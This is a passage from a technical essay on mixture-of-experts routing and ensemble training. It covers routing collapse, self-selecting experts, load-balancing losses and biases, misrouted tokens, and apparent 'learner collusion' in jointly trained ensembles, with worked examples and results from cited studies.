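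An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row, 64 steps apart. In ordinary training, recovery took an average of 796 steps, counting experts that had not recovered by the end of the run as 1,024. Removing the difference added 44 steps to that average, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58. In models that limited how many tokens each expert could take, it added 59 steps to an average of about 811.

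So the training signal does help bring a neglected expert back, though a delay of 6% to 7% suggests that this part of the signal has a modest influence. The experiment did not test whether recovery times follow the logarithmic or power laws, which the researchers checked only in equations built to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The neglected experts had also been in use before, and an expert that had never learned anything would presumably be harder to bring back.

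### Are the experts gaming the router?

All the experts learn from one shared prediction error, and in an ordinary router nothing rewards an expert for its share of tokens. Collapse can still look like competition between experts, because a few of them end up with most of the tokens.

The router also gives little opportunity for taking credit from a partner. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the change in error from giving expert *i* slightly more weight, and let *ḡ* be the average of these values, weighted by the current probabilities. In Xu and colleagues' equations, the expert's score changes at the rate

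$$p_i(\bar g - g_i).$$

An expert's score rises only if extra weight on it would reduce the error by more than the average across experts. Suppose the correct output is 10, and two experts with equal weight produce 12 and 0. The combined output is 6, which is too low. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's weight, *g*, is −48 for the first expert and 0 for the second, and the average is −24. The first expert's score therefore rises at a rate of 12, and the score of the second, which outputs 0, falls at the same rate. In Eurisko, by contrast, the rule H59 could get full credit for other rules' discoveries by adding its name to them.

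Ordinary routing collapse is therefore a case of concentration without credit capture. The leading experts are better at the time, but routing doesn't account for how well the neglected experts would have done, or could do with more training.

A serious argument for calling collapse gaming is that selection can favour being chosen even if no part of the system has that as a goal. Langdon's experiments didn't reward programs for being long, but inactive code spread because it helped their descendants survive. Likewise, an expert with a feature that attracts tokens, such as a long router vector, might keep getting trained and so keep that feature. In Kiselev's model, an expert's score rises because the router selected it, whether or not the expert helped, and that alone is enough to produce collapse.

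The argument is right that gaming needs no intention, but its comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Langdon's populations contained hundreds of competing programs, and selection could favor those that happened to be better protected. A mixture of experts has a single copy of each expert, and gradient descent changes it only in ways that should reduce the error on the current tokens, regardless of how the change will affect the expert's supply of tokens later. A router vector can grow longer, but only when giving its expert more weight on the current tokens would reduce the error. Kiselev's model leaves out this link to the error. It shows that a reward for being selected would be enough to cause collapse, but it doesn't show that real routers provide such a reward.

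Researchers sometimes describe routing as a game. *Congestion or Temperature?* models it as a congestion game in which the players are the tokens, which choose between experts as drivers choose between crowded roads. When experts are almost equally busy, the game predicts nearly the same behaviour as an ordinary softmax with a higher temperature. A good fit between the game and a router's behaviour would therefore not be evidence of strategy, even by the tokens.

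### Experts that select themselves

The case for gaming is stronger when experts determine their own scores. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the router in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*. Every expert starts processing each token, and only those that respond most strongly finish processing it.

In this design, expert *i* first multiplies the token's representation by a matrix *D<sub>i</sub>*, which compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. The length of that list as a vector, called its norm, is the expert's score:

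$$\text{score}_i(x) = \lVert x D_i \rVert.$$

The *k* highest-scoring experts continue, and a softmax of their scores sets their weights. Lv and colleagues propose that an expert responds strongly to inputs it can handle well.

This lets an expert raise its score without getting better at the task. Each expert next multiplies the compressed list by another matrix, *U<sub>i</sub>*. If *D<sub>i</sub>* doubled and *U<sub>i</sub>* halved, their product would stay the same, and so would everything the expert computes from it. But the expert's score would double for every token, so it would win many more of them.

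Lv and colleagues asked whether some experts might become "egoistic" by always producing larger activations than the rest. They tracked average activation norms in a model with 12 layers and eight experts per layer. Experts in the same layer had similar norms for nearly all of training. Early on, some experts in the middle and upper layers had much lower norms than the others, but the gap closed without intervention, and closed sooner with a load-balancing penalty.

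Without a balancing penalty, the self-selecting experts also shared the tokens more evenly than conventional ones in 11 of the 12 layers. The best self-selecting model averaged 44.5% on eight language tasks, compared with 43.7% for the best conventional model, though a gap this small could be partly due to chance.

These results make it unlikely that one expert was inflating its scores much more than the others. They do not rule out all the experts in a layer inflating their scores together, because the experts' norms would still match. Lv and colleagues also report that the new design selects experts more confidently, meaning that the softmax puts more weight on the highest-scoring experts. Larger norms alone would have that effect. Scores of 11 and 10 give weights of 73% and 27%, while scores of 22 and 20, which have the same ratio, give 88% and 12%.

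Two things restrain norm inflation. The norms affect the prediction error only through the weights of the experts that run, so gradient descent pushes an expert's norm up only when more weight for that expert would reduce the error. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters, large ones faster. If *D<sub>i</sub>* and *U<sub>i</sub>* each have a squared size of 1, doubling one and halving the other raises their total squared size from 2 to 4.25, so weight decay would tend to undo the change.

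It is less certain that the norm measures competence. Lv and colleagues removed the routers from two finished models and selected experts by their norms instead. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Mixtral 8×7B kept up to 95% of its original accuracy. Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 78% to at most 38%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared selected and unselected experts on the same tokens. Selected experts had higher norms in every layer of OLMoE, but results were mixed in a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. None of these models was trained to select experts by norm, so a model trained that way from the start may well do better.

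Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, went further and removed the ranking too. Each expert has its own adjustable threshold, *b<sub>i</sub>*, and an activation strength of

$$G_i(x) = \max\left(0,\ \lVert x D_i \rVert - b_i\right).$$

An expert runs whenever this strength reaches a threshold shared by all experts. The number of experts per token isn't fixed, so one expert can run without displacing another. If running more often reduced the error even slightly, every expert could end up running on every token, and the model would lose the computational savings that justify the design.

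A penalty prevents this. One part of it multiplies the fraction of tokens on which an expert runs by the expert's average activation strength, and averages the result over all experts. The same increase in activation strength therefore adds six times as much to the penalty for an expert that runs on 60% of tokens as for one that runs on 10%. Another part discourages the model from using many more experts on some tokens than on others. The whole penalty grows by a fixed percentage at every training step while too many experts are running, and shrinks when too few are. At 2% per step, it can increase ten-billion-fold in about 1,160 steps.

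At the start of training, nearly every expert ran on nearly every token because Liu and colleagues had set the thresholds close to zero to give all the experts some early training. The high activity was therefore not a sign of inflation. As the penalty grew, activity dropped sharply to the target and stayed near it. The smallest model reached a perplexity of 28.3, against 31.2 for a conventional mixture of experts with about the same computation.

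The researchers also dropped the part of the penalty that evens out use between experts. A few experts then ran far more often than the rest, but perplexity rose only from 28.34 to 28.41. Either most of the extra use was warranted or it did little harm.

Neither paper reports an experiment designed to detect an expert inflating its score. One test would be to double *D<sub>i</sub>* and halve *U<sub>i</sub>* for a single expert partway through training, with the penalties switched off. If the expert soon lost the extra tokens under normal training, the shared error would be enough to prevent self-selecting experts from inflating their scores. If the expert kept the tokens while the model's predictions got worse, that would be credit capture.

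## Does load balancing put the external objective back in charge of routing?

Load balancing prevents routing collapse by rewarding equal use of the experts, which is not the external objective either. Load balancing greatly improved predictions in the 256-expert language model of *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. But a model also needs each token to reach experts that handle it well, and rewarding equal use can interfere with that.

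### The balancing loss

The usual method adds a second term, called the auxiliary or balancing loss, to the model's prediction error. For *N* experts and a batch of tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i.$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability it gives that expert before picking the top few. Developers multiply the term by a small weight, such as 0.01.

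Suppose each token goes to one of four experts, which receive 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the tokens, and the average probabilities equal these fractions. The loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. With equal use it would be 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. The 2017 version penalized the variance of the loads divided by the square of their mean, which is 1.08 here. Whenever the fractions and probabilities match, the two versions differ by exactly 1, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

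Gradient descent can't adjust the fractions directly, because they change in jumps as tokens switch experts. It works through the probabilities instead. If the router gives expert *i* a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>* for some token, the balancing loss changes that expert's score at a rate proportional to

$$p_i(\bar f - f_i),$$

where *f̄* is the average load, weighted by the token's probabilities. For a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this average is 0.52. The busy expert's score therefore falls at a rate of 0.126, and each of the others rises at a rate of 0.042.

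The prediction error and the balancing term change an expert's score by the same formula, except that the prediction error uses the expert's effect on the error in place of the expert's load. As Yoon and colleagues point out, the balancing term does not depend on what the experts compute. An underused expert therefore gains tokens whether or not it handles them well.

### Learning and hardware

Developers balance the load across experts so that each expert gets enough tokens to learn from and the hardware runs faster. They place a large model's experts on different processors, and the next layer can't start until the busiest expert has finished. With one expert per processor, loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would make the layer take up to 2.8 times as long as equal loads.

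These aims call for balance over different sets of tokens. The hardware needs the current tokens to be spread equally across experts. Learning only requires that each expert get plenty of tokens over the whole of training. An expert that specializes in legal language could receive no tokens for many batches and still learn to process it well.

### When balancing penalizes specialists

Suppose the four experts specialize in mathematics, code, law and fiction. If a batch contains equal amounts of each subject, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the balancing loss is 1. If a batch is all mathematics, the mathematics expert gets every token and the loss is 4, the highest possible value. If the system splits the mixed batch into four single-subject batches and averages their losses, the result is also 4, even though the total loads are equal. The router could reduce this loss only by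 sending some tokens to experts in other subjects, such as mathematics to the fiction expert.

Large training runs often do split batches in this way. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, explains that each group of processors works on only a few sequences of text at a time, often all from a single subject. Most open-source training software calculated the balancing loss separately for each of these small batches.

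They propose that the processors pool their token counts before calculating the loss. In the example, the pooled fraction is 0.25 for every expert, so the mathematics batch scores 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1, and the loss no longer pushes its tokens towards other experts. The researchers compared the two approaches in models of three sizes. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
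|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 13.6% → 15.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 48.1% → 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 42.1% → 46.3% |

Pooling helped because the pooled tokens were more varied, not because larger samples give steadier counts. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the loss from a small random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch. The sample was the same size as a small batch but had the full mix of subjects. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with pooling.

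The small-batch penalty's strength alone does not explain its higher perplexity. Cutting its weight to a half or an eighth gave perplexities of 8.154 and 8.159, still well above 8.038. Experts also specialized less with small batches. No expert's selection frequency rose above 0.15 on mathematics or code, whereas with pooling many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

Switching to pooled counts partway through training undid only part of the damage. Switching a tenth of the way through recovered a little over half of the possible gain in perplexity, and switching halfway through recovered about a third. This fits Kiselev's finding, in a much simpler model, that a router can stay in an early pattern after what caused that pattern is gone.

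Small-batch balancing, which is meant to prevent collapse, therefore caused internal drift. Experts received tokens because they were underused, the model predicted less well than a fair alternative, and a different allocation rule restored its performance. This was not credit capture, because the extra tokens did not depend on anything the experts did.

Pooling did lengthen each training step in the largest model, from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, mostly because loads were less even at any given moment. When Qiu and colleagues added back the small-batch loss at 1% of the weight of the pooled one, the step time fell to 1.59 seconds and perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795. A weak penalty that makes better use of the hardware can therefore be combined with a stronger one that helps the model learn.

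### Balancing with biases

DeepSeek balances the load on its experts mainly by adding a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes this method, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 and V4 models. Each bias starts at zero. After every batch, the system lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small amount, typically 0.001, and raises the bias of each underloaded expert by the same amount. Gradient descent treats the biases as constants, so they do not interfere with the gradients from the prediction error. DeepSeek-V3 also used a balancing loss that encourages each sequence to spread its tokens more evenly across experts (*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*).

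Suppose four tokens each need one of two experts, and the router gives these scores:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A gets the first three tokens and B gets the fourth. While this lasts, each batch shifts the biases 0.002 towards B. After just over 100 batches, the difference between the biases exceeds 0.2, and token 3 switches to B. The loads are now equal, and the total score has dropped by only 0.2. Moving token 2 instead would have lowered it by 0.6.

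Han and Zhong show that this is an approximate way of solving a classic assignment problem, with the biases acting as prices. Let *s<sub>ti</sub>* be the router's score for token *t* and expert *i*, and let *x<sub>ti</sub>* be 1 if that expert gets the token and 0 if not. With *T* tokens and *k* experts per token, the problem is

$$\max \sum_{t,i} s_{ti}\,x_{ti} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ti} = k, \qquad \sum_t x_{ti} = \frac{kT}{N}.$$

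If the scores stay fixed and the steps are small enough, every expert's load ends up within *N* − 1 tokens of the target. For a model like those in Han and Zhong's experiments, with 64 experts and about 24,600 tokens per expert in each batch, the load is within 0.3% of the target. Real scores change throughout training, and for that case Han and Zhong prove a guarantee that requires the step size to shrink in a particular way.

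The solution gives up as little of the router's total score as possible, which helps the external objective only if a higher score means a better prediction.

### More similar router vectors

The balancing loss also makes the experts' router vectors more alike. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* compared two one-billion-parameter models that started out identical, one trained with the balancing loss and the other with biases. It measured the cosine similarity between the experts' router vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In three layers, the similarity averaged 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases, making it nearly three times as high with the loss when averaged across the layers.

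The paper's explanation is that the prediction error adjusts only the vectors of the experts that ran, so each vector becomes a kind of summary of the tokens its expert has handled. But the balancing loss adjusts every expert's vector on every token, which makes these summaries less distinct.

But similar vectors don't necessarily route tokens worse. Adding the same vector to every expert's router vector makes them all more alike, yet it changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, so the router still picks the same experts with the same weights. The model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss, which penalizes large router scores. The z-loss tends to push all of a token's scores in the same direction, while the pushes from the balancing loss cancel out across experts (−0.126 and three times 0.042 in the earlier example). Some of the added similarity may therefore come from the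 z-loss and have little effect on routing. Perplexity differed only slightly, at 15.09 with the balancing loss and 15.01 with biases.

A third model in the same study had the most even load of the three but the worst perplexity, at 15.40. Its router had no trained parameters. It kept a running average of the tokens each expert had received and sent new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages, with biases to even out the loads. The model's busiest expert received 3.7% more tokens than average, compared with 8.4% under ordinary biases and 52.6% under the balancing loss.

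### Does the method matter?

Neither of the two main methods consistently outperforms the other in direct comparisons. The last row of the table comes from *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Measure | Balancing loss | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 4 sequences | Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 512 sequences | Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.038 | 8.080 |
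| Han and Zhong | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* | Training perplexity (lower is better) | 15.09 | 15.01 |
| Chen and colleagues, batch size 512 | Exam accuracy (higher is better) | 42.74% | 42.46% |

Han and Zhong trained 216 models to find good settings for each method. But they used a small text collection, which each model must have read roughly 200 times, so their result may not carry over to ordinary training. The balancing loss produced the most even loads in their study, but in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* it produced much less even loads than biases did.

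The set of tokens over which use is balanced seems to matter more. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models at Amazon with 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and number of sequences. They used Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, including Korean, Hebrew and Thai, so that they could measure specialization by how concentrated each expert's tokens were in a single language. When they balanced over a single sequence, more equal use meant less specialization. Balancing over more sequences reduced this trade-off, and with enough sequences all four methods tested worked well.

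The effect also appeared in a model with 9.6 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences spread the load with nearly the same evenness, but predictions improved as the number of sequences rose, especially on specialized text such as mathematics papers.

Hardware limits can reverse this advice. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert can process at once and skip the rest. When Falke and colleagues imposed strict caps, strong balancing over small batches gave the best predictions, because the loss from skipped tokens outweighed the gain from specialization.

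Chen and colleagues balance load across many batches without pooling counts across processors. Their loss compares the router's current probabilities with a running average over earlier batches. With a batch size of 32, their model scored 42.88% on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 41.96% with the standard balancing loss. With a batch size of 512, the gap was smaller, at 43.18% against 42.74%. The smaller gap is consistent with small batches causing the problem, though changing the batch size also affects the rest of training.

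*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the largest study, found smaller effects. Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models and concluded that the number and size of experts matter far more than the balancing settings. The worst setting combined a very low loss weight with no biases, which suggests that too little balancing does more harm than a poor choice among reasonable settings. Biases also hurt performance when a layer had several hundred experts. Li and colleagues suspect that the usual bias step of 0.001 is too coarse with that many experts. With 1,024 experts, the average routing probability is only about 0.001.

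These results are compatible with pooling being important, because Li and colleagues varied the weight of the balancing loss and the use of biases, not the number of sequences pooled. Small models can also hide differences. When Falke and colleagues repeated their 98 small runs on an ordinary mix of training text, prediction error no longer tracked how well a router combined specialization with equal use of experts.

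### Does the pressure to balance relax?

If routers needed balancing mainly to get every expert started, the pressure for equal use might fade late in training and leave more room for specialization. An early version of *Congestion or Temperature?*, from April 2026, appeared to have measured this. In its congestion game, a token that uses expert *i* pays a cost of

$$-q_i + \gamma \mu_i,$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the expert's quality, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is its load and *γ* measures how much crowding matters. Across checkpoints of the open model OLMoE, the estimate of *γ* rose from 14 to between 36 and 39, and later fell from 27 to 9.

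The November 2026 revision withdrew this finding. The calculation divided the router's scores by their average size, so its result depended on where the scores were centred. Adding the same number to every score does not affect routing, but at one checkpoint adding 0.5 changed the estimate from 31.5 to 76.0, and adding 1 changed it to 46.8.

The new analysis also fits a softmax temperature, whose effect is hard to distinguish from crowding's. In a layer with 64 experts, a *γ* of 10 has roughly the same effect as raising the temperature by 0.16. When the temperature can vary, the best estimate of *γ* is zero in 223 of 224 combinations of layer and checkpoint. The fitted temperature falls from 0.95 to 0.90 early in training and rises to 1.08 by the end.

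The actual division of tokens among experts hardly changes after the first checkpoints, and the busiest expert receives between 4.0 and 4.4 times the average load throughout. These measurements come from a single model and 673 tokens of text. Training could also have built the pressure to balance into the router's ordinary scores, where this method would not detect it. The measurements no longer provide any evidence that this pressure relaxes.

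### Tokens sent to the wrong experts

Even perfectly balanced routing can send tokens to the wrong experts. If the router swaps a hundred mathematics tokens with a hundred legal ones, every expert's load stays the same, but the predictions may get much worse.

Yoon and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the router's choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of experts for each token. On the hardest 7% of tokens, the best set gave the next token a probability 20.4 points higher than the router's choice did.

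The researchers trace the problem to training, which scores only the experts that ran. Balancing losses and biases can make the router send tokens to underused experts more often, but they depend only on loads and router probabilities, which don't indicate whether a different set of experts would have predicted a particular token better.

Three other open models had similar gaps on hard tokens. The table gives results for the last mixture-of-experts layer of each.

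| Model | Router's set ranked first | Router's set in top ten | Gap to best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8% | 36.7% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 44.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6% | 26.2% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.4% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |

OLMoE's router clearly beat the chance rates of 3% and 30%, so the failure varies in severity. In Qwen's first and middle layers, the gaps were 11.4 and 12.8 points.

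### How much better were the alternatives?

Picking the best set after the fact could produce a gap this large by itself. Suppose no set is better than any other in general, but the probability each gives to a particular token varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 33 would then beat the average by about 21 points, close to the gap in Qwen. The better sets do exist inside the model and give the next token a higher probability, but a router has to choose a set before that token is available.

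The token treated as correct may also be one of several good ones. Yoon and colleagues used solutions that reached the correct answer, but a solution might continue equally well with "so" or "thus". A set of experts that gives a higher probability to the word the model happened to write is not better at mathematics for that reason. They acknowledge that lucky tokens may exaggerate the room for improvement.

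The router's own set of experts rarely ranks first, which is weak evidence of bad routing because of how the researchers created the alternatives. For each one, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores for the token, added random noise to the scores and picked the new top eight. The router's own set has no noise, so it sits near the middle of the alternatives. If each of 32 independent alternatives had an even chance of beating it, it would rank first about once in four billion tokens, even though the noise was as likely to hurt as to help.

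Comparing the router's choice with the average alternative avoids both problems. Yoon and colleagues report that the choice followed this average closely, so on hard tokens the router's finer distinctions among its 32 favourite experts seem to add little.

Falke and colleagues provide better evidence that routers miss useful allocations they could have learned. They reserved four experts for each language and restricted the tokens most typical of one language, about half of all tokens, to that language's experts. The router chose among those four experts for the restricted tokens and routed the rest freely. This arrangement predicted held-out text better than any of the fully learned routers, and it used no knowledge of the next token. Restricting every token to its language's experts performed worst, since digits and punctuation appear in all eight languages. The result comes from an artificial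 mix of languages, where a good allocation is unusually easy to specify.

### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could learn to choose better experts by retraining the final layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions. Whenever the model gave the next token a probability below about 90%, they tried other sets of experts. If another set did better, training raised the scores of experts found only in that set and lowered the scores of experts found only in the router's original choice. After retraining, the model routed tokens normally, without trying alternatives.

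They then gave the original and retrained models 160 attempts at each of 90 competition problems. They measured the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts was correct. For both Qwen and GPT-OSS, the retrained model did slightly better at most numbers of attempts. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and present them as a sign that better routing is possible, not as a practical method.

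Even this modest claim needs a further control, because the study did not compare the retrained router with one given ordinary training on the same thousands of correct mathematics solutions. The gain might come partly from the extra training. The margins of error account only for randomness in the attempts, not for the choice of problems or variation between training runs.

Retraining did not close the gap either. On the same solutions as before, the share of hard tokens on which the router's choice ranked first rose from 0.6% to 1.9%. But the probability that choice gave to the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best set grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. When the retrained model wrote its own solutions, the gap was 20.5 points, although hard tokens had become less common, falling from 9.8% to 8.2%. A simple router may be unable to represent the better choices, or much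 of the gap may come from sets that only looked better once the next token was known.

Yoon and colleagues suggest evaluating a few alternative sets of experts during the original training, so that the router also learns from choices it did not make. Running those extra experts takes more computation, which is what people use a mixture of experts to avoid. No one has tested whether the benefit would justify the extra computation at full scale.

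## Do ensemble members trained together fake their diversity?

An ensemble needs no router, because every member runs on every input. Even when all the members have the same fixed weight, developers have to choose how to train them, and they usually train each one separately to reduce its own error. Training them together to reduce the error of their average often produces a worse ensemble, even though the average is what people will use. One explanation is that members trained together disagree in ways that look useful but don't improve the ensemble.

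### Why averaging helps

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean of their predictions, 11, has a squared error of only 1, because one prediction is too low and the other too high.

To see how this works in general, let *y* be the target, *f<sub>j</sub>* the prediction of member *j*, and *f̄* the mean of all *M* predictions. Each member's error has two parts:

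$$f_j - y = (f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - y)^2}_{\text{average individual error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - \bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

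In the example, the ensemble's error (1) equals the members' average error (10) minus their diversity (9). *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this identity to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s. Diversity can't be negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than the members' average error, but it can be higher than the best member's. If the true value is 10, for instance, a member that predicts 10 is exactly right, but averaging it with one that predicts 14 gives 12.

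*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the identity is a form of the bias-variance decomposition. If the members' errors are independent, equally large and zero on average, averaging *M* members divides the expected squared error by *M*. Five members with an expected squared error of 1 each then have a joint error of 0.2 and a diversity of 0.8. If all five make the same mistake, diversity is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

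More diversity is certain to lower the ensemble's error only if the average individual error stays the same, and changing the members' predictions usually changes both diversity and that average.

### Four ways to train an ensemble

In independent training, each member learns from its own error alone. Neural networks trained this way differ because they start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Boosting trains members one after another, and each new member is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A third method trains each member on its own error but adds a penalty when its errors resemble those of the others. Joint training adjusts all the members together to reduce a single loss, the error of their averaged prediction.

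Suppose the target is 10 and the first member predicts 8. Independent training moves the second member towards 10. A common form of boosting trains it to predict the missing 2, then adds the two predictions. Joint training can leave the first member at 8 and move the second to 12, so that their average is 10.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared independent and joint training on ImageNet with eight types of network. It measured the accuracy of the whole ensemble on images held out from training. The table shows five of the eight network types.

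| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 MobileNet | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Independent training won with all eight, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points.

### Shifts that cancel out

Jeffares and colleagues blame "learner collusion", in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose the target is 0 and two members both predict 0.2. If one shifts up by 1 and the other down by 1, they predict 1.2 and −0.8.

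| | Before the shifts | After the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −0.8 |
| Average individual error | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Diversity | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble error | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The members now look very diverse, but the ensemble's predictions have not changed. "Collusion" describes this pattern in the outputs and does not imply a motive.

The original paper says joint training has two goals, low individual error and high diversity, and argues that members can easily inflate diversity. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, object that this inflation brings no benefit even on the training data. In the example, diversity and average individual error both rise by 1, and the joint loss stays at 0.04.

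The objection is correct, and the gradient shows why. With squared error, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to any member's prediction is

$$\frac{2(\bar f - y)}{M},$$

which is the same for every member. Nothing in this loss directly rewards members for moving apart. But once they have moved apart, nothing pulls them back together either. Independent training does pull them back, because each member pays for its own shift.

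### Tests for false diversity

To study the change from one kind of training to the other, Jeffares and colleagues blended the two losses:

$$L_\beta = (1-\beta)\times\text{average individual error} + \beta\times\text{ensemble error}.$$

Training is independent when *β* is 0 and joint when it is 1. In the example, opposite shifts of size *s* add (1 − *β*)*s*² to the blended loss. Shifts of 1 add 1 to the loss under independent training, 0.1 when *β* is 0.9, and nothing under joint training. If *β* were above 1, larger shifts would lower the loss without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this problem arises for a wide range of losses, so developers can't encourage diversity by raising *β* above 1.

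They then trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression tasks and looked for three signs of collusion. The first was excessive diversity. On new data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of *β* but rose sharply as *β* approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's error.

The second sign was constant offsets. The researchers subtracted from each member's predictions their average difference from the ensemble's predictions. This correction leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. In the example, it would bring both members back to 0.2 and reduce diversity from 1 to 0. In the jointly trained ensembles, it typically removed about half of the diversity.

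Finally, members that offset each other should depend on each other. Removing one of the shifted members in the example raises the error from 0.04 to 0.64 or 1.44. The researchers removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random. This greatly increased the error when *β* was close to 1, but had little effect otherwise.

These tests show that much of the diversity was false, but they don't show that the false diversity caused the poor results. A constant offset that cancels on the training data also cancels on new data, so it does no harm as long as every member of the ensemble is kept. On one of the four tasks, predicting the performance of Facebook posts, diversity rose steeply but the ensemble's error hardly changed.

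Shifts that cancel on the training examples do harm only if they fail to cancel on new ones, which may happen when the shifts vary with the input. For example, shifts of +1.3 and −0.6 in a two-member ensemble would move the average by 0.35. Jeffares and colleagues also suggest that a colluding ensemble may amount to a single model split into parts, which would lose the usual benefit of averaging models that make different mistakes.

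They found some support for this in image classification. On two standard sets of small images, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training loss and loss on new images. But their training loss also fell more slowly, so a failure to generalise was not the only problem.

The researchers tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members from each training step, so that particular members could not consistently offset another's shift. Diversity fell, but the ensemble performed no better. Each member learned from only part of the data and became weaker, which cancelled the gain from reducing collusion.

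### Members that stop learning

More recently, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) found a failure on the training data itself. In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, they trained ensembles of eight adapters to answer multiple-choice questions. Adapters are small sets of extra weights, here attached to one shared language model. The ensembles were trained with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Diversity is again the average individual loss minus the ensemble's loss. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the training questions.

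| Training | Ensemble loss | Average individual loss | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (*β* = 1) | 0.2610 | 4.3658 | 4.1048 |
| Blended (*β* = 0.9) | 0.0199 | 0.0607 | 0.0408 |
| Independent (*β* = 0) | 0.0039 | 0.0051 | 0.0012 |

Joint training did 67 times worse than independent training on the very loss it was meant to minimise. Overfitting can't explain that.

The cause appears to be that some members stop receiving a useful training signal. When an ensemble averages probabilities, joint training gives member *j* the following weight on each example:

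$$r_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the member gives to the correct answer. Suppose one member gives it 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The first gets 99.9% of the weight and the second about 0.1%, whereas independent training would give each of them half. A member that is confidently wrong therefore receives almost no correction as long as another member is right.

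Joint training seems to have produced only apparent diversity among eight ensemble members in a Llama model with three billion parameters. By the end of training, three of the eight chose the same letter for every question in one test. Each member's loss was worse than that of uniform guessing, even though their average predicted well. Doubling the number of members to 16 raised the ensemble's loss on new questions from 0.61 to 0.96.

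Lin and colleagues' remedy is the same blended loss. It changes a member's weight to

$$\beta r_j + \frac{1-\beta}{M},$$

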